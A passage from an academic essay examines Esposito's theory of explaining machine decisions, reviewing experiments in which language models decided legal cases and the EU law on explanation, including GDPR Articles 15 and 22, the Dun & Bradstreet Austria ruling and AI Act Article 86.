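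Cabitza's remark about probabilities points to a gap in Esposito's argument. The first half of her article is about opaque networks, but the second half is about machines that set out every step. Her main evidence for the second half is a 2021 book on statutory interpretation by Douglas Walton, Fabrizio Macagno and Giovanni Sartor, who model legal arguments in a formal notation and admit that it may confuse readers more than it helps them. Excessive precision is a plausible complaint about models of that kind, but a strange one to make about a deep network.

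### Experiments with language models

Language models fit neither half of the article, because they are opaque and yet write fluent legal prose with the usual hedges. Judges have begun to consult them. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked several models what "landscaping" means, in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, though it had swayed the human judges a little.

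Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found similar rigidity on a much larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, whereas people balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied far less than people's. Asking for reasons affected the humans but made little difference to what the models decided.

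Purushothama and colleagues found that models answered inconsistently when the question was reworded. They put 138 insurance disputes, including the one about the navigation device, to 15 models in nine phrasings each. Some phrasings only reversed the order of "yes" and "no", while others added a negation. Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairings produced the same decision under all nine phrasings. This overstates the problem, because one phrasing was a double negative that would confuse people too, and most of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same decision under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. At best, its responses predicted the majority view of human participants 83% of the time, while a program that always answered "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

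Models also disagree with one another. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a 2025 study by Filevine, the legal software company where he works. The study collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract for a better offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breach becomes profitable, but GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude's rate by 24.4 percentage points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.

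None of this shows that the models reason well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The human examiners complained of text that "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably score higher, but it is harder to guess whether they would also be less rigid, since rigidity is not simply a lack of ability.

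### Whether this is the ambiguity Esposito means

A model that answers "covered" to one phrasing of a question and "not covered" to another has given two answers, each of which may be clear. Litigants can rephrase the question until they get the answer they want, but this does not give anyone a justification with two reasonable readings. A vague justification does not provide two readings either. If a court says only that it has considered all the circumstances, the loser has no rival interpretation to argue for. The split between GPT-5 and Claude comes closer to this kind of ambiguity, because it matches an old dispute among lawyers about whether a contract is a promise or an option to pay damages instead. But a client who consults only one of the models will not see the other position.

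A language model could, however, write that the navigation device "served the car's journeys", and the insurer could find the same two readings in the phrase. Esposito's argument against counting this as ambiguity is that a machine has no perspective of its own and algorithms "do not mean anything", so it makes no sense to ask what the machine meant. This is hard to reconcile with Luhmann's theory, in which readers construct the meaning. Courts regularly interpret statutes that hundreds of legislators passed without sharing a single intention. If readers can find two reasonable interpretations in a statute, they can also find them in a text that nobody meant anything by.

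Václav Janeček, a lecturer in law at Bristol, denies that language models interpret the law. In *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?* he proposes that lawyers supply the competing readings of a rule, such as a ban on vehicles in a park, and use a model only to estimate which reading is closest to the text. He may be right that a model does not interpret the law when it writes a justification, but people can still interpret that justification afterwards.

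Esposito's premise that machine-written justifications lack ambiguity therefore fails for language models, but their justifications do lack an author who will stand by one of the readings. Lawyers in the next case will quote what a human judge wrote about accessories back to her, and she will have to account for it. Quoting a model's earlier answer back to it would achieve little if a change of word order can reverse the answer. Posner had something like this in mind when he said that in a close case he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

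The experiments give more support to Esposito's broader fear that machines will narrow the freedom of interpretation, though not for the reason she gives. The models that Katz and Zamir tested made rigid decisions, whatever the style of their explanations. If every court used the same model, lawyers would also have fewer conflicting judgments to cite on appeal.

### Contestation in Esposito's two articles

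In the *Sociologica* article, Esposito argues that explanations help people to contest what a machine has done, but her 2021 article suggests that they may make this harder. The 2021 article already contains this tension, because in its first half she recommends explanations as a way to give users a form of control.

The best way to reconcile the two is to look at who receives the explanation. In the *Sociologica* article, each user gets a different one. Such explanations resemble the manuscripts that changed from reader to reader before print. A judgment, by contrast, is one text for the parties, the appeal court and everyone who later has a similar case. Its wording has to stay the same for all of them, and they can disagree about it only if it allows more than one interpretation. If a system gave the insurer one justification, the car owner another and the appeal court a third, it would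 be following Esposito's general advice, but it would make a proper appeal impossible because the parties would have no common text to argue about.

Law then becomes a special case with an extra requirement, and the general theory can stand. But the boundary between law and other settings is not sharp. A loan refusal starts as an exchange between a bank and its customer and may end in court, where the customer will want to hold the bank to its explanation. She also doesn't always need ambiguity to contest the refusal. The most useful thing the bank could have told the woman with the payslips was that it refused her because she lives in postcode A. That statement has only one reasonable reading, and her lawyer could have used it to challenge the decision.

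## European rules on explaining automated decisions

Esposito believes that European law already treats explanation much as she does. In the *Sociologica* article, she cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies and public bodies use personal data, and the European Commission's September 2022 proposal for a directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Esposito quotes the last two of these rights. She also cites official guidelines on the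 regulation to say that companies owe people "motivations" and not a complex explanation or the full algorithm.

This is correct but incomplete. She leaves out the word "necessarily": the guidelines call for "not necessarily" a complex explanation, which leaves room for cases that need one. Under the guidelines, companies should also find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria they relied on, and a company can be wrong about which criteria it relied on. She also omits Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

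### The liability proposal

The proposed AI Liability Directive dealt with compensation for harm done by AI systems. People who sue over such harm normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault led to the harm, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the system did. Esposito says the proposal addressed this by abandoning the requirement of transparency and adopting a "presumption of causality". She thinks that in practice companies would have had to explain convincingly that they had done everything necessary to avoid the problem.

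The proposal did contain such a presumption, but alongside a duty to disclose evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have compelled AI providers to hand over evidence. The law firm Freshfields, in *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, lists the disclosure duty together with rebuttable presumptions about breach and causation. If a company withheld evidence about a high-risk system, the court could presume that it had breached its duty of care. A convincing explanation would not have been enough on its own, because the claimant could have asked the court for documents to test it.

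The directive never became law. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that it did so because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025; European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

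The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), its intended companion, became law in late 2024. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It too combines disclosure with presumptions. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose only complaint is that a bank refused her a loan.

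### A phone contract for €10 a month

The most important test of Esposito's reading came two years after her article. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit, and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her.

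An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself sufficiently. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more. She went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court said the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the other information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, how much of this the GDPR required.

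In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, delivered on 27 February 2025, the Court settled the lawyers' argument about Article 15, ruling that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Its main reason was that people cannot properly contest a decision, as Article 22 entitles them to, without understanding why it was made.

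Much of the Court's reasoning resembles Esposito's. The Court held that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also considered what "meaningful" means in the EU's various languages. The Dutch word suggests usefulness and the Romanian one relevance, while the English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another.

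But the explanation must also set out "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, a phrase the Court repeats in its formal ruling. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company must explain this even when the operations are complex. The income rule in the earlier loan example would not meet this requirement, however well the applicant understood it.

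Dun & Bradstreet's own explanation is a less clear test of Esposito's view. It would probably have failed her standard as well, since a customer can't make sense of a refusal when she is told that her credit is very good. The Court said the agency had to explain how the real assessment had come out differently from the one it had shown the customer. Esposito would presumably want the same, but her theory only requires that explanation to make sense to the customer, while the Court also requires it to be true.

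### What counts as the procedure actually applied

The judgment does not require companies to use models that people can follow. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the agency to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can obtain this counterfactual information without examining the model's inner workings. If that is enough, the law requires an explanation that is faithful to how the model behaves, and a company can provide one even if the inner workings remain obscure.

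The judgment does not quite establish this middle position, though it would be a sensible one. The Court does not explain how a counterfactual, which describes no procedure and very little of the principles, can satisfy a right to an account of both. The Court also did not have to face the hardest case. The expert's list suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a formula it could have written down but preferred to keep secret. With a deep network, nobody may be able to state the procedure, and the company would have to hope that counterfactuals were enough.

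The Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the customer to check that the decision was really based on it. It worried that companies could otherwise give false information undetected. The Court of Justice did not include this requirement in its answer or adopt the expert's list of scores. The customer is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but not necessarily to the means of checking it.

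### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

Article 13 sets duties for the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, towards the deployer, which uses it. It does not directly entitle people such as loan applicants to anything. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. The Act calls this transparency, but it is closer to what Esposito calls explainability, since a deployer can learn how to interpret a score without being able to follow how the model produced it.

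Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems in Annex III, but not those that help run critical infrastructure such as roads and water supplies.

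Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. This matters for Esposito's complaint that the law holds fully automated decisions to a higher standard than human ones, because a loan officer who relies on a score now has to account for the score too. However, Article 86 requires less detail than the Court of Justice does. A deployer might accurately state that the system recommended refusal but say very little about what led to the recommendation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides an equivalent one.

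The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before Article 13.

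Hardly anyone seems able to use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. Under the Omnibus, the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, this means a private bank could introduce a scoring model in 2026, leave its design unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. It would still owe one under the GDPR for fully automated decisions.

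### Access for people who can check

Regulators, courts and auditors need enough access to a system to check whether the company's explanation of it is correct.

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets entitled it to tell the customer nothing more. The Court of Justice held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

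The Digital Omnibus gave the European Commission's AI Office the power under the AI Act to order companies to give access to their systems and explain them. The Office can also inspect premises, appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through these authorities.

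Esposito mentions this kind of oversight only in a footnote, where she reports that, according to Bibal and colleagues, legal duties to explain have two purposes: to let people understand a decision and act on it, and to let public authorities check whether it is lawful. Her theory is about the first purpose. But she also promises that explanations will let users verify what a machine has done, a task European law gives largely to people with access to the system. Her account would be stronger if it left verification to them too. The applicant could then get a short explanation fitted to her situation, while someone with access made sure that it matched the model.

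### Hildebrandt on justification

Mireille Hildebrandt, whose work on legal interpretation Esposito draws on, takes a different position in the same issue of *Sociologica*. She thinks that even a correct explanation of how a system reached its output lacks the justification that the law most needs. If a judge convicted someone of murder because the judge had eaten a bad breakfast, describing the breakfast would explain the verdict but give it no legal basis. Describing a model's calculations likewise gives its output no legal basis.

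Hildebrandt therefore rejects the charge of a double standard. In her view, a decision by a person or a machine stands only if there are legally valid reasons for it. Esposito wrote something similar about judges in 2021, but Hildebrandt applies the idea much more widely. Governments may act only within their legal powers, and a bank, though it has more freedom, must still respect contract law, data protection and the rules against discrimination. Esposito asks for reasons that the user can understand, but a bank that tells an applicant it doesn't lend to people in their postcode has given an understandable reason that may well be unlawful.

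Hildebrandt thinks technical explanations can still be useful. Someone who sues a company usually has to prove her case, and an explanation may provide the evidence of unlawful bias that she needs. But an explanation used this way helps a customer challenge a bank's decision and doesn't justify that decision.

Hildebrandt would rather have people examine the design choices behind a system, especially its proxies, the measurable things that stand in for what the designers want to know. Even counting the cups in a building requires someone to decide whether an espresso glass is a cup. Designers of a credit model must decide what counts as being unable to repay a loan and which data might predict it, and they often choose data because they are cheap and easy to obtain. Hildebrandt wants the people affected to know about these choices so that they can contest them. In the Austrian case, the data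 that the expert wanted disclosed included the customer's date of birth, address and sex. The judgment entitles the customer to learn whether her address counted against her, but does not clearly entitle her to learn why anyone thought an address was a fair guide to whether she would pay €10 a month.

This approach is practical for opaque models because designers can record what they chose and why, even if they cannot follow what the model does afterwards. It cannot replace tests of the model, however, because although Hildebrandt is right that people choose the data, the methods and the goals, they do not choose every pattern the model learns. In the earlier example, the bank's designers let their model use postcodes but did not decide that it should refuse everyone in postcode A, so no record of their decisions would have revealed that it did.
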